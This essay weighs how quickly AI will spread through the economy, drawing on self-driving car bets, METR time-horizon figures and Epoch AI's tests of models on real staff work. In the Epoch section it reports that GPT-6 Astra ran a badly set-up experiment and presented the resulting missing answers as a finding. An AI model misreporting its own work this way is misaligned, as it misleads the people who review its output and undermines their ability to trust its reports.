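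According to the British magazine Prospect, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if the models keep improving quickly. One reason is safety. They have studied hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, which often failed in real use. Another is the number of unusual situations AI has to handle, such as those self-driving cars meet. These reasons reinforce each other where errors have serious consequences, because a company needs wide use to find the rare failures, but can't responsibly allow wide use until it has found most of them.

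*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual impacts don't show AI to be continuous with past technologies, because impacts may be gradual at first and then speed up. Waymo's history gives this objection some support. The company took years to offer driverless rides to the public, but its paid rides then grew tenfold in under two years. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from the slow early years would have missed that growth. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that robotaxis still provide a tiny share of American car trips, some ten years after the companies' first big promises.

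Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for work on training models with human feedback, denies that driving is a good guide to other AI deployment. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he described losing about a dozen even-odds bets, made in 2016 and soon after, that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He still thought that people drew too strong a lesson from the delay. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the rare exciting ones matter most, whereas software engineers can write tests and think again. He considered it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it had held back driving.

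Christiano also disputed the common view that the delay showed a failure of expert judgment. Most people in technology had told him that 50 percent was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. Executives' promises did not reliably reflect what their engineers believed.

Driving may also be harder than it looks. Humans evolved to perceive things and react quickly, so a task most adults find easy could be as difficult for a machine as engineering or science. A commenter on Christiano's post added that developers can improve a language model by making it bigger, but a car's model has to run on a chip in the car. Another commenter estimated that Tesla's chip used less than 1 percent of the car's range, that ten times the computing power would take about 6 percent, and that another factor of ten would cripple the car.

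The likelihood ratio measures how much the lost bets should count against optimists. In April 2016 Christiano put the chance of ten cities at 60 percent, which gave a miss a 40 percent chance. A sceptic who had said 30 percent gave a miss a 70 percent chance. The ratio is 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75, which would raise a reader's trust in the sceptic over the optimist from 50 percent to 64 percent. A dozen bets on the same event don't multiply this ratio, since they all won or lost together. Christiano concluded that the update toward scepticism was real but small, which seems about right.

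Christiano's next forecast, in 2023, was more accurate. He guessed that it would take about two and a half years to reach ten of the 50 largest cities. Waymo was operating in ten cities by March 2026, although he later replied that he suspected some of them still had waiting lists and that his criterion would be met slightly late. He added that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

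The best reply to Christiano is that checking is less effective than it sounds. A test finds only the kinds of error its author thought of, and reviewing an agent's work can take as long as doing it. Some software mistakes, such as leaking private data, are also hard to undo. Another commenter on his post concluded that the gap between supervised assistance and full autonomy is huge, and expected AI assistants well before AI that could replace workers outright.

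Christiano conceded much of this. One of the main lessons he drew was that, throughout machine learning, the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is bigger than it looks from benchmarks. The remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly that gap closes on tasks where people can check the work.

### Half the time, or nearly always

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of that gap. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

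A system that succeeds half the time is good enough for a demonstration but not for most jobs. METR also reports time horizons at 80 percent success, which are much shorter. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. But the curve METR fits implies a rough value. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of h, the odds of success on a task of length t are

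odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4. Putting in 137 minutes for h and 25 for t gives β ≈ 0.81. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99, which requires

t = 137 ÷ 99^(1/0.81) ≈ 0.5 minutes

By this estimate, a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would succeed almost every time only on half-minute tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, and they double every 3.6 months, the success rate on a task that models complete half the time today would reach 80 percent about nine months from now and 99 percent nearly two and a half years from now.

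The half-minute estimate for 99 percent success is a long extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimate lies beyond that flat range and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but dependable success still arrives well after occasional success, whatever the exact number.

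METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimate of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

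A single measurement can mislead a careful forecaster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, while its predecessor, released less than three months earlier, had a horizon of about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative, but warned that the 95 percent interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original 24. The two numbers come from different sets of tasks, and the newer set is harder, so this doesn't prove that the January forecast was right. But the March estimate was so uncertain that a result like it was quite likely even if the forecast was right,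 so it justified a smaller revision than it seemed to.

### Work without an answer key

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

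Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they apply to employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, which the researchers counted as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

One of the errors shows that checking can be hard. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect the setup.

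In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. Multiplying probabilities helps explain how a model could score that high and still not complete any task to that standard. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had an 82 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about one time in seven.

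By the same arithmetic, the last improvements in reliability can have a sudden effect. At 98 percent per requirement, the model would meet all ten 82 percent of the time. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. This level of reliability was enough because a bad chart is easy to spot and replace.

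OpenAI's own figures, published in November in *Research acceleration*, vary just as widely by task. The company estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve models, so an average reliability for "AI agents" would be a poor guide to either.

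### How far businesses have gone

AI adoption is broad, but use is still light. Narayanan's slides estimate that workers used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, though this is an early estimate that newer models have probably made out of date. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* show that by late 2026 a quarter of American businesses used AI, as did more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

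These figures don't settle the debate. Both sides could have expected them, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption, and three-quarters of businesses don't yet use AI. Christiano's argument implies faster adoption where people can check the work, and computing firms are well ahead of other businesses. The figures also measure only how many businesses use AI, not whether anyone reviews its output.

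Better evidence would come from uses where errors do serious harm and nobody checks the result before it takes effect. Robotaxis are the clearest example so far. If such uses stay rare for years after models become reliable at work that people can check, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look much stronger. If they follow within a year or two, driving will look like an unusually slow case.
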